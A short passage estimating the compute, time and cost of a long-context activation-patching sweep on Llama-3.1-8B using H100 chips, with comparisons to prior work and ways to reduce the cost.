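A model with P parameters, L layers and states of length d needs roughly 2Pn + 2Ldn² operations to read n tokens. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations to read its full context of 131,072 tokens, and attention accounts for more than two thirds of them. An H100, a common data-centre chip, would take about 17 seconds at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second. The cache for each version takes up 16 GiB, so both caches and the model fit on one chip with 80 GB of memory.

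Each swap is much faster, at about 0.9 seconds, because the model reads each version once and then reruns only the last 4,096 tokens for each swap. With 200 books and six matched tasks, reading both versions takes 11 hours. Swapping the bands, the single layers and everything above each layer takes about 65 swaps per item, or 260 with two positions and two directions. These would take another 75 hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the whole sweep would cost about $260.

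Real code would probably be several times slower, and the controls would add to the total. Bigoulaeva and colleagues needed 24 hours to patch 100 short prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model, although they also tested every pair of layers. A 70-billion-parameter model would take about six times as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter one and need several chips to hold it. Most of the computation comes from the single-layer sweep. A researcher could run the sweep at 8,000 tokens and swap only the three bands at 128,000, which would reduce the long-context part for the smaller model to about 15 hours.
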